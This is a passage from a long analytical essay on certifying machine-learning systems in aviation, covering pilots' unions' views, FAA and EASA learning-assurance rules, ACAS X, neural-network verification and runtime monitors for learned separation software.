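| AI assists with maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |
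| AI takes over a controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight (comfort alone 3.62) |

On a scale from 1 to 7, acceptance averaged 4.34 across the scenarios, with 4.47 for monitoring pilots' bodies, 4.27 for the go-around and 4.20 for assigning crew. The midpoint of that scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga states, so the average response was barely positive. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents, 171 people, rejected at least one scenario.

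The answers on monitoring pilots suggest that professionals disagreed widely, although EASA concluded that they had no clear opinion and were not polarised. Respondents were spread almost evenly from "not at all comfortable" (13 percent) to "totally comfortable" (18 percent), which the middling average does not show.

The survey gives the pilots' associations only limited support. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards accepting an AI that starts a go-around by itself, which ECA would reject. They also put accountability mainly on the organisation that deploys the system (39 percent) and least on the human user (6 percent), whereas ECA and IFALPA hold that ultimate responsibility lies with human operators.

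A survey of this kind cannot show whether a system is safe or how people would behave after a year of using it. EASA circulated the questionnaire among its AI contacts and through digital channels, so the respondents were self-selected and may not resemble pilots or controllers in general. The scenarios also raise questions of privacy, fairness and employment, so a low score may not be a response to opacity.

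### Whether the position protects jobs

Critics can point out that the people who want humans to make every decision are paid to make those decisions. IFATCA lists possible job losses among the effects of automation. ECA and IFALPA want a legal agreement that would collectively compensate professionals for the data used to train AI, a demand that has little to do with whether anyone can understand the system.

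Pilots reply that nobody has shown the alternative to be as safe. An information paper for the ICAO Assembly (2025) argued that automation should be a resource for crews, and that no design replacing pilot input had proved safer than two qualified, rested pilots. EASA commissioned a study of flying with fewer pilots, and ECA took the final report as a sign that the single-pilot concept was not ready, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Airlines have a financial interest too, since smaller crews would cost them less.

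The unions' interest in the outcome is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong, and Rudin has no cockpit job at stake. The argument that someone must be able to judge and refuse justifies less than the unions want, because it does not establish how many people an airline should employ. Demands for a particular crew size need separate evidence about workload, incapacity and emergencies.

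### Automation that crews already cannot explain

The other objection is that pilots already trust autopilots and engine computers whose software they could not explain. If that is acceptable, it seems arbitrary to reject a neural network for the same reason.

According to IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), pilots need to know what state a system is in, how to respond to it and how to disengage it, and they need to understand its structure well enough to avoid surprises. They do not need to read the code. The makers of conventional software can explain it for them.

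The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. In two crashes that killed 346 people, flight-control software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The example supports IFALPA's demand that crews know what their systems do. It supports a ban on opaque systems less strongly, because the MAX software was conventional and its makers could trace its behavior.

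IFALPA's conditions could also allow some opaque systems. A machine-learning landing aid that behaves predictably, shows its status clearly and switches off at once might meet all of them. To exclude it, the pilots' bodies have to rely on their other demand, that certifiers and investigators be able to see how a system produces its output. Because that demand concerns certification and investigation, it would apply even if the crew could refuse all of the system's advice.

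## The case for freezing the system before certifying it and holding its designer accountable

The pilots' associations want certifiers to be able to see how a system produces its output. The FAA and EASA accept that this may be impossible for a large neural network, and they are prepared to approve some networks anyway. Under their approach, a company trains a model, freezes it, gathers evidence about the frozen version and is responsible for how it performs. The company has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but nobody has to understand every weight.

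### Why ordinary certification breaks down

A conflict-detection aid for controllers might receive the position, height, speed and planned route of every aircraft in a sector, along with the winds, and mark any pair that seems likely to lose separation in the next ten minutes. The controller then decides what to do. In a conventional version, engineers write equations that project each flight forward, and a reviewer can check each one against a requirement. In a learned version, the engineers train a neural network on recorded traffic.

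Engineers can still use ordinary methods to show that the computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the arithmetic detects conflicts, because nobody can trace the network's weights back to requirements.

Code coverage, one of the main measures used in software testing, is also of little use for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of a conventional program their tests have exercised, because an unexercised branch could contain a mistake. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage while revealing almost nothing.

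Failure analysis has a similar problem. Engineers usually list the ways each part can fail, such as a pump leaking, seizing or running slowly, and work out the consequences. The learned aid might miss only those pairs of aircraft in which one is a rare type climbing through a strong tailwind, and no engineer would think to list that. The FAA concedes that a model's anomalous behaviour may not even be identifiable. It proposes stress testing the model extensively, then testing it further once it is part of a system and an aircraft. Such tests can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only in the conditions they include.

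Britain's rules have the same gap. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems.

### A tool with an accountable designer

The FAA's roadmap keeps the existing regulations wherever they work. Those regulations require a manufacturer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. The FAA expects them to be adequate for learned AI, but the methods of showing compliance have to change. An aircraft that already has a standard certificate must be certified again before its maker can add AI.

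The FAA insists on treating AI as a tool because people who think of software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would. A tired controller slows down and sounds unsure, but the conflict-detection aid could handle a hundred complicated encounters and then miss a simple one without any sign of difficulty. The agency therefore wants pilots to learn how the system behaves and malfunctions. It also keeps AI out of crew resource management, the practice of sharing work and challenging each other's decisions in the cockpit.

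EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", and its virtual co-pilot can renegotiate tasks with the pilot, whereas the FAA warns that a system containing AI is not another human with whom pilots can reason or negotiate. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since EASA also leaves accountability with people at Level 2, but the wording could matter to a pilot flying alone who mistook the software's agreement for a second opinion.

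In the FAA's scheme, a designer who takes over responsibility from the operator must specify which duties remain with people and which requirements the system has to meet. The designer of the conflict-detection aid might promise to detect conflicts between airliners above 24,000 feet and leave military formations to the controller. If the aid then missed two ordinary airliners at cruising height, the designer would have to account for it. This only partly meets IFATCA's demand that controllers' responsibility should shrink as automation grows, because the FAA makes an exception wherever the law places the duty elsewhere, and a roadmap cannot change a controller's legal duties.

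Freezing the model makes it easier to hold its designer accountable. The FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. A company that releases a fixed version has chosen that version and had the chance to examine it. If the system kept learning at a control centre, it might acquire a fault from the local traffic months after delivery. The FAA thinks systems that keep learning might need new regulations, for example on continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

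### The first American case

The FAA wants companies to gain early experience with AI in areas such as small drones. Level D may be enough for a drone system even if its failure could cause a loss of control, because the acceptable risk is higher than for passenger flights.

Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, started with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to airline pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins deliberately chose a level D function. The company described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results to the FAA. The two sides then used an issue paper, the FAA's document for settling novel certification questions, to record what evidence would show compliance with the rules.

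That agreement is progress, but the case was easy because the pilot can ignore the suggestion and a bad one mainly wastes fuel. Collins could presumably also compare the network with the algorithm it replaced, which isn't possible for a network trained to find patterns that no existing program captures.

Working case by case lets a project proceed before general rules exist. It also leaves the next applicant unsure whether the same evidence will be accepted, and the FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. In 2024 the agency planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on AI in certification by the end of that year, and to issue position papers on particular uses in early 2026. No later FAA policy on certifying AI appears to be public. The agency's list of draft certification policies, *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for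 Comment*, was empty on 28 September 2026.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Europe began with general guidance. EASA addresses the loss of traceability through learning assurance, which extends development assurance to a model's data and training. Developers must show that the model meets its requirements, generalises (performs well on cases it was not trained on) and is robust (tolerates noise and unusual conditions).

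Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to the finished item and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the shape a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of EASA's objectives shows what the maker of the conflict-detection aid would have to do.

The developer states the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the aid is meant to work. It might specify certain sectors above 24,000 feet, a maximum of 40 aircraft at a time, named aircraft types and a minimum quality of radar data. The definition has to be realistic because every later step depends on it. The pilots' association ECA warned Halldale that an AI system outside its domain may stop giving answers or invent them without alerting the user.

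The developer sets requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, then verifies the data against them. Even labelling is difficult for this aid, because recorded traffic contains very few losses of separation, since controllers prevented them. To label an encounter as a conflict, someone has to calculate what would have happened if the controller had not intervened, and any error in that calculation becomes an error in the training data.

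EASA also wants evidence that the data leave no gaps in the domain. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into small cells and count the examples in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), which describes proof of completeness as a major engineering hurdle. There can be too many cells to fill. If ten quantities describe an encounter, such as the two aircraft's speeds, headings and rates of climb, and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are ten billion cells. A million recorded encounters could fill at most one cell in 10,000. Many of the empty cells describe situations that cannot occur or do not matter, but the developer has to justify leaving them out.

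The developer documents everything from the raw data to the final training run, so that an auditor can establish how a given version was made. The test data must stay separate from the training data. People also have to decide how many errors are acceptable, because no training method can settle that. If the aid marks a pair of aircraft at the slightest sign of danger, it will miss few conflicts but raise many false alarms, and controllers may start ignoring it.

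To verify the trained model, the developer measures its performance on independent data and checks whether small changes to the inputs cause sharp changes in the output. EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform on new cases than in the tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives one such limit. For a fixed model and *n* independent test cases, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than *ε* is at most exp(−2*nε*²). With 15,000 encounters and *ε* = 0.01, that chance is at most about 5 percent.

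A margin of one percentage point is still very loose for a safety function. The calculation also holds only if future traffic resembles the test cases, which testing cannot guarantee.

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on less powerful ones. Small rounding differences could push a borderline pair of aircraft below the alert threshold, so the developer must show that the conversion has not made the model worse. If the control centre later replaces its computers, the developer must work out which parts of the evidence still hold.

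Engineers and auditors need the system's output explained in enough detail to find faults. Controllers need an explanation they can use in seconds, such as which two aircraft are in conflict, where they will be closest and what climb rate the aid has assumed. For engineers, EASA allows techniques such as heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a result. These resemble the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin distrusts. When the model can't be fully understood, EASA expects extra safety measures instead of refusing approval outright, which is where it differs most clearly from the pilots' associations.

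Once the aid is in service, the organisation using it tracks its performance, looks for unexpected behaviour and keeps records for investigators. The organisation also watches for data drift, a growing difference between current traffic and the training data.

The steps explain what a developer must achieve more clearly than how to achieve it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital* (2026) already applies EASA's guidance to a digital twin (a computer replica) of British en route airspace, but its safety argument is unfinished and is not intended to meet future certification requirements.

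### Europe's proposed rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA presents the proposal as the aviation response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it deals with data-driven systems, with other techniques to follow.

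The proposal bans learning in use. EASA told Halldale that it does not permit continuous learning during certified operations. Developers may train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. EASA also limits how critical an AI system may be, at least initially, and describes both restrictions as boundaries within which innovation can develop.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training site, lists the exclusions in more detail: systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that learn online, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose work no human independently checks. If that summary is accurate, the limit on criticality may be slightly looser than in the 2024 concept paper, which ruled out the top two assurance grades. The concept paper also barred developers from claiming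 a lower grade for a model merely because it was a small part of a larger system.

The proposed rules can have little effect without a second proposal, which is meant to connect them to the existing regulations for aircraft, operations and air traffic management. EASA planned it for 2026 but had not issued it when AVweb reported on the agency's work in September. Until it does, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects, much as the FAA does with issue papers. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, even though the proposed rules cover Level 2.

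EASA's technical guidance has meanwhile advanced further. Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published in June 2026, addresses operations with a remote or absent user. It also addresses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge.

A program trained by reinforcement learning does not have to keep learning in use. A developer could let it practise in a simulator for months, freeze it and then certify the result. Such a program is harder to check, though, because its actions change what happens next. If the conflict-detection aid also proposed turns, each turn would create a new traffic situation, and a fixed set of recorded encounters could not show where a series of turns would lead. The developer would have to rely heavily on the simulator, and so would need evidence that it was realistic.

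The regulators' position is harder to defend for operations with no human present. At Levels 1 and 2, a controller or pilot may catch an error that the tests missed, but at Level 3B nobody can, so the case for safety has to rest entirely on the designer's evidence. Proposed Issue 03 is a consultation on guidance and doesn't authorise such operations.

### The missing industry standard

Both regulators want industry to supply the detailed methods. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, has worked on them since 2019. Its main document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers aircraft equipment and air traffic systems.

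SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The first issue of the standard would cover only supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers, and only frozen models, which do not adapt in use. A developer could not use it for anything above level C or the equivalent for air traffic software. The conflict-detection aid would fall within that limit only if a missed conflict counted as a loss of safety margin that the controller could normally recover from.

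Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. The EUROCAE working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The document was still a draft on 2 October, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

Even once published, the standard will not cover human factors or information security, which the committee is studying separately. The committee's analysis of reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, a year after EASA published draft guidance on the subject. Companies will therefore have official objectives for some systems well before they have an agreed way to meet them.

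### What a freeze gives up

Suppose that after three months in service, the conflict-detection aid's records show that it often misses conflicts involving one type of turboprop. A version that learned in use might correct the fault within days. The frozen version will keep missing these conflicts until the designer has retrained it, assured the new version and released it. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications bring demonstrable safety benefits, so a delay can reduce safety as well as cost money.

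The regulators' best reply is that people can work around a fault that stays the same. The air traffic service can warn every controller about the turboprop or switch the aid off when one is in the sector. It could not rely on that warning if the aid's weaknesses changed from week to week.

Freezing a system also avoids two problems that learning in use can cause. If controllers in a busy sector routinely dismissed alerts, an aid that learned from their reactions might stop producing alerts there, including the ones that mattered. Two neighbouring centres could end up with versions that gave conflicting results for the same pair of aircraft at their boundary.

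This defence is convincing for software that helps to keep aircraft apart. It is weaker for a fuel-saving routing tool whose suggestions people can check without time pressure, because freezing that tool forgoes more benefit and adds less safety. EASA applies its ban to safety-related systems, so whether routing tools must be frozen will largely depend on whether it classes route planning as safety-related.

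The limit on criticality also has drawbacks, because it keeps learned software out of the functions where a safer design might save the most lives. EASA notes that aviation's high standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI. That could be a loss if learned models perform better, but Rudin would probably welcome it, since people can often follow the rules in these systems.

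### When the traffic changes and the model does not

A frozen model can become less accurate as air traffic changes. Airlines buy new types of aircraft, wars close airspace and planners redraw routes, so an aid trained on last year's traffic may have to handle encounters that are rare or absent in its training data.

The FAA would handle this as it does with conventional equipment, whose software can also become outdated. Before approval, the agency requires the developer to consider the conditions expected over the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA addresses the change through the continued operational safety programme, which deals with problems in certified aircraft.

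A broken assumption can be harder to notice in a learned system than in an equation. An engineer who knows that an equation assumes a maximum climb rate can predict when it will fail. A neural network's assumptions are hidden in its weights, so people have to look for signs of trouble in its performance.

For the conflict-detection aid, those signs may be hard to find. If it fails to mark a dangerous pair and the controller turns one aircraft in time, there is no incident to investigate. If it marks a pair and the controller acts, nobody knows for certain whether the alert was necessary. The air traffic service would have to replay the traffic without the controller's instructions to find out how often the aid was wrong. Monitoring can make up for much of the ageing, but only if someone does this work regularly and sends the results to the designer.

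The organisation that holds the evidence of how the model performs is often not the one accountable for it. The air traffic service has the recordings, while the designer has the training data and can produce a new version. If their contract does not require them to share information, the designer could be responsible for a decline in performance that it cannot observe.

### Whether a careful process shows that the system is safe

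A developer could follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a model with a dangerous flaw. The documents would show that the developer worked carefully, but they would not show that the aid detects every conflict. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, industry representative Ford argues that certifiers should judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional software.

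The criticism is partly unfair, because learning assurance includes tests of performance and robustness as well as paperwork. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can certify a model across a very large range of inputs. Testing could not cover everything in conventional software either, so aviation has long relied on a disciplined process for it.

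However, process evidence provides less assurance for a learned model than for hand-written software. A good process lets reviewers read each requirement and each part of hand-written code, so they have many chances to find mistakes in the product itself. They can review a neural network's training data and procedure, but they learn little from reading its weights. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence about the network's behaviour to reach the same confidence.

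The FAA and NASA are exploring a way to organise such evidence. A developer would argue that the system has three "overarching properties", rather than follow a fixed list of activities. Intent means the stated purpose is the right one, correctness means the system fulfils it, and innocuity means anything else the system does is harmless. For the conflict-detection aid, a developer could support the first two with a good specification and extensive tests. Innocuity, which the FAA calls the largest challenge for AI, is harder to support because nobody can identify which parts of the network do something beyond detecting conflicts.

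Freezing the model ensures only that the evidence still describes the software in use, so it does not meet that challenge. To protect passengers from what the evidence leaves out, the regulators mainly limit how critical a learned system may be. As they relax that limit, they will need better evidence or some other protection against a model's mistakes.

### What the designer can answer for

The FAA would hold a company accountable even for behaviour it could not predict. This may seem unfair, but it follows from existing certification practice, in which a developer takes responsibility for the design and must be able to provide assurance that it is acceptable. If it can't, it can narrow the operational design domain, add safeguards or keep the product off the market. A developer that is uncertain about the model therefore has a reason not to release it, and can't use that uncertainty as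 an excuse if it does.

This is a good reason to make the company answer for its decision to release a version. It helps an investigator less, because the company may still not be able to explain why the aid missed a particular pair of aircraft. Who must pay for the harm is a separate legal question.

Responsibility can also be unclear within the industry. One firm may supply the data, another train the model and a third build it into a controller's display. EASA's documentation requirements would help establish which firm introduced an error, provided each kept its records. The FAA names both the designer and the maintainer as accountable, which matters if a different company takes over the updates years later.

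The FAA's roadmap does not cover SMART, but the agency could still choose to freeze and reassess each version of the routing tool, and to state what Air Space Intelligence is accountable for.

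## The case for confining an opaque system within proven limits instead of understanding it

Some engineers would allow learned software into the most critical jobs but limit what it can make an aircraft do. In their view, passengers need a guarantee about behaviour, for example that two aircraft will never come within five miles of each other. If the guarantee holds, nobody has to know why the software turned an aircraft left rather than right.

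Engineers can get such a guarantee by proving properties of the software itself, or by surrounding it with a simpler system that takes over before the software can do harm. The second method is especially attractive for self-improving systems because the guarantee comes from the simpler system, so the maker can in principle retrain the software inside it without starting the safety case again.

### How ACAS X decides when to alert

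Aviation has already accepted a collision-avoidance system whose individual decisions nobody wrote. For ACAS X, engineers chose the goals and assumptions, and a computer worked out the best advisory for each situation. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which airliners carry today and which follows hand-written rules. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

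*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation, which treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results are partly random. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken now.

A state *s* describes the situation. For climb and descend advisories, it consists of the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they come too close horizontally. An action *a* is an advisory. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them, plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not act. The transition model *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random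 and that the pilot takes a variable time to respond. The cost *C* is very large for a collision and much smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer then calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total cost of giving advisory *a* in state *s* and choosing the best advisories from then on. It uses a formula called the Bellman recursion:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

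The sum covers every possible next state *s*′, and "min" selects the lowest-cost advisory *a*′ available there. The cost of an advisory is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, provided the system makes the best choice at each later step. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft meet, where the cost depends only on whether they collide, and works backwards in time.

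Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 100 to a new advisory. In some state, staying silent leads to a collision 2 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of 200. Telling the pilot to climb reduces the risk to 0.1 percent, for an expected penalty of 110, including the 100 for the advisory. That is lower, so the system alerts. Twenty seconds earlier, the expected penalty for staying silent might have been only 50, because the system could still have alerted later, so it would have waited.

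Manufacturers load a table of the results into the equipment. Sensors never locate the other aircraft exactly, so in flight the equipment considers several possible states, each with a probability *b*(*s*), and averages the cost of each advisory over them: Σ *b*(*s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*). It adds costs for factors the model leaves out, such as descending close to the ground, and shows the pilot the advisory with the lowest total cost. If several aircraft are near, it finds each advisory's highest cost against any one of them, then picks the advisory for which that cost is lowest.

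### What people understand about the table

People understand ACAS X in the sense that they wrote its assumptions and can repeat the calculation, but they cannot predict every entry in the table it produces. Katz and colleagues show a simplified table in which the best action in one region is to stay silent although a collision is imminent. Neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision there, so an advisory would only add a penalty. Without that explanation, the entry looks like a mistake. In another region, where the aircraft are at nearly the same height but still some way apart, the best action is to wait until it is clearer which one will end up higher.

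Engineers can explain both features after seeing them. Whether silence before an unavoidable collision is what pilots want depends on human judgement, because people set the penalties that the system minimises. A higher penalty for advisories means fewer nuisance alerts but more risk. The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternately simulating and adjusting the logic. It also flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and later evaluated it during nine months of ordinary flying, which revealed the need for further changes.

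ACAS X is therefore a useful but imperfect precedent. Regulators accepted decisions that nobody had written individually, largely on evidence about how the whole system behaved. But those decisions still came from a model that people had written, and a neural network trained on recorded traffic has no such model.

### Proving things about a neural network

The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, are too large for many aircraft computers. Each covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes, and there are five of them for horizontal manoeuvres alone. Julian's neural networks solved the storage problem by approximating the tables, but it was unclear whether the approximation could be trusted.

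In 2017, researchers at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. The logic for horizontal manoeuvres uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If an engineer knows which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that ordinary algebra can check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check. Reluplex avoids most of that work by considering a neuron's two cases separately only when the proof requires it.

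A verification program can check, for example, whether a collision-avoidance network always recommends climbing when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it can show that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the stated range. Such a proof is much stronger than a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried. Katz and colleagues credit the collision-avoidance networks with helping to start the field of neural-network verification.

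Proving that a system follows a rule is only as useful as the rule, and recent work has found a problem with some of the rules. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) convert the tables into binary decision diagrams that give exactly the same advisories and take up less than three megabytes each. A binary decision diagram is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state in which identical branches merge, so it stores each repeated pattern only once. When the researchers checked ten rules from the Reluplex work against the diagrams, four failed for at least one of the five tables.

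The networks are supposed to imitate the tables, so researchers had proved that some networks obeyed rules that the original system breaks. The 2017 work checked the rules on only some of the 45 networks, which may explain part of the discrepancy. It remains unclear whether the tables or the rules are wrong, and Boniol and colleagues ask which should count as the truth about the system.

They also compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table gives no alert, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it gives a manoeuvre. An average over all states would obscure the lower figure, because most states need no alert. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, and Julian's networks did well in simulations. Even so, a developer could not use the safety of a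 table as proof that the network is safe.

Engineers can now check every state of the exact ACAS Xu logic against a written rule and get a counterexample if the logic violates it. They can do this for only one intruder at a time, because the diagrams they use keep the final advisory but discard the costs the system needs to weigh several intruders against each other.

A flight's safety depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft respond, so a rule about single advisories cannot guarantee it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addresses this by modelling the network and the aircraft together and calculating the probability of a bad outcome. Its guarantee therefore depends on the model of how aircraft and pilots behave. Every proof about a network applies to one set of weights, so retraining the network requires a new proof.

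### A monitor and a trusted fallback

In runtime assurance, a complex controller whose software remains unproven flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks the aircraft's state. A switching rule determines when control passes to a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to assure in the usual way. The developer applies the strictest assurance to the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and hopes to justify less strict assurance for the complex controller.

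Suppose a learned program keeps airliners apart, and two of them fly towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. They close at 15 nautical miles a minute and must stay at least 5 miles apart. The fallback is to turn them in opposite directions, which takes 90 seconds from the alarm until they stop closing. They could close by 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 miles in that time, so the monitor must act when they are still 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 miles apart.

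If it waited until the aircraft were 20 miles apart, they could meet after 80 seconds, before the turns had taken full effect. Any delay also raises the limit, and a ten-second-old radar update would raise it to 30 miles. The limit depends on how fast the aircraft are closing, so two aircraft on parallel tracks could fly 6 miles apart without triggering anything.

This calculation is conservative, because turning aircraft begin to close more slowly well before the 90 seconds are up. The monitor therefore takes over at 27.5 miles, even though the learned program might have planned a small, efficient turn for a minute later. The monitor has to intervene early enough to guarantee safety but rarely enough that the learned program is still useful. Engineers can ease this conflict with a faster fallback or a better prediction of where the aircraft will go.

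Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one way to do this on a modified F-16 fighter. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It calculates how close the aircraft would come to its limits during the manoeuvre, to check that it would stay within them throughout. It also checks that the manoeuvre would end in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. The aircraft counts as safe only while both checks succeed.

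An abrupt switch to the backup manoeuvre can startle a pilot or spoil a manoeuvre that was nearly safe, so Guardrails blends the two commands. The pilot has full control well inside the limits. As the aircraft nears a limit, the system mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, which replaces the pilot's command entirely at the boundary. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, height and area, even when the pilot tried to break them.

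The flights show that the method works on a full-size aircraft, but they did not test it against other traffic. They also did not test it on learned software, because a human pilot was flying. Because Guardrails overrides the pilot, the flights point to a conflict with the pilots' associations, which want crews to be able to override any automation that acts on an AI system's output. The associations should have no reason to object to a monitor that restrains only the software.

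### Does a hand-written limit make learned software safer?

In simulations, programs that learn to separate aircraft by trial and error already do well without a safety layer. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes one that tells each aircraft to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Aircraft almost never came within 500 feet of each other, with or without fixed routes, and the program outperformed an earlier design. Aziz and Wei rely on the collision-avoidance systems TCAS or ACAS X to handle any conflict the program fails to resolve.

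Simulations alone cannot show that an opaque system is safe enough. If it completed 1,000 simulated episodes without a failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000 episodes. Aviation's limits for catastrophic failures are around a million times stricter, so engineers want a guarantee that does not depend on counting failures.

The obvious way to guarantee safety is to add a filter that blocks unsafe commands. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests such a filter on simulated delivery drones with faulty satellite navigation. Each episode had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes, and two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision. The simulated navigation errors were as misleading as possible, making nearby drones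 appear farther away than they were.

The filter gave each moment a safety score based on the distance between two drones and how fast they were closing. It worked out the most dangerous positions consistent with the navigation data, then blocked any command that would lower the score by more than a fifth in the next second. A second version fed the same worst-case positions to the learned program as if they were real, without restricting its response.

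Blocking commands made no measurable difference to safety, except with one setting, which reduced it. Correcting the program's inputs cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over different levels of navigation error. But when navigation was accurate, the correction raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 because the program reacted to dangers that did not exist.

Zongo and Wei explain that the filter looks one second ahead, while the program has learned sequences of moves lasting many seconds. Blocking one move could disrupt the rest of the sequence. They still consider the filter useful, because engineers can prove that its commands satisfy the safety condition whatever the program does, and no such proof exists for the corrected inputs. But if the drones come just as close with the filter as without it, the condition is probably the wrong one.

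This is a problem for anyone who wants to confine software without understanding it, because the method with a proof did not help and the one that did relied on the opaque program's judgement. The result does not rule out better filters. Zongo and Wei wrote their filter by hand and added it after training, and it could only change the drones' speed. They also cite other work in which a program and its safety condition performed well when trained together.

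Monitors also depend on accurate data, just as the programs they watch do. A faulty sensor caused software on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down, and bad data could likewise cause a monitor to force an aircraft off a safe path. Zongo and Wei assume that each drone knows its heading correctly, and they acknowledge that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat their method.

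### When fallbacks get in each other's way

Two aircraft can usually avoid each other if both follow the same rule. With a third aircraft, a turn away from one may be a turn towards another. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air. Each starts from a position where it could avoid either of the others on its own. All three try to stay clear but still come too close, because no set of turns keeps every pair apart. Engineers call such a position a "leaky corner".

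Finding every leaky corner in advance would mean analysing all the aircraft together, which quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Choi and colleagues therefore train the taxis to avoid crowded positions and keep a filter for the most urgent pair. They simulated busy traffic near San Francisco with a required separation of 1,500 feet, running each method 25 times. Eight taxis merged into a single corridor in one scenario, and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the other.

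| How the program was trained | Merging: time too close | Merging: mean trip | Crossing: time too close | Crossing: mean trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.055% | 676 s | 0.058% | 987 s |
| With the filter | 0.042% | 618 s | 0.129% | 781 s |
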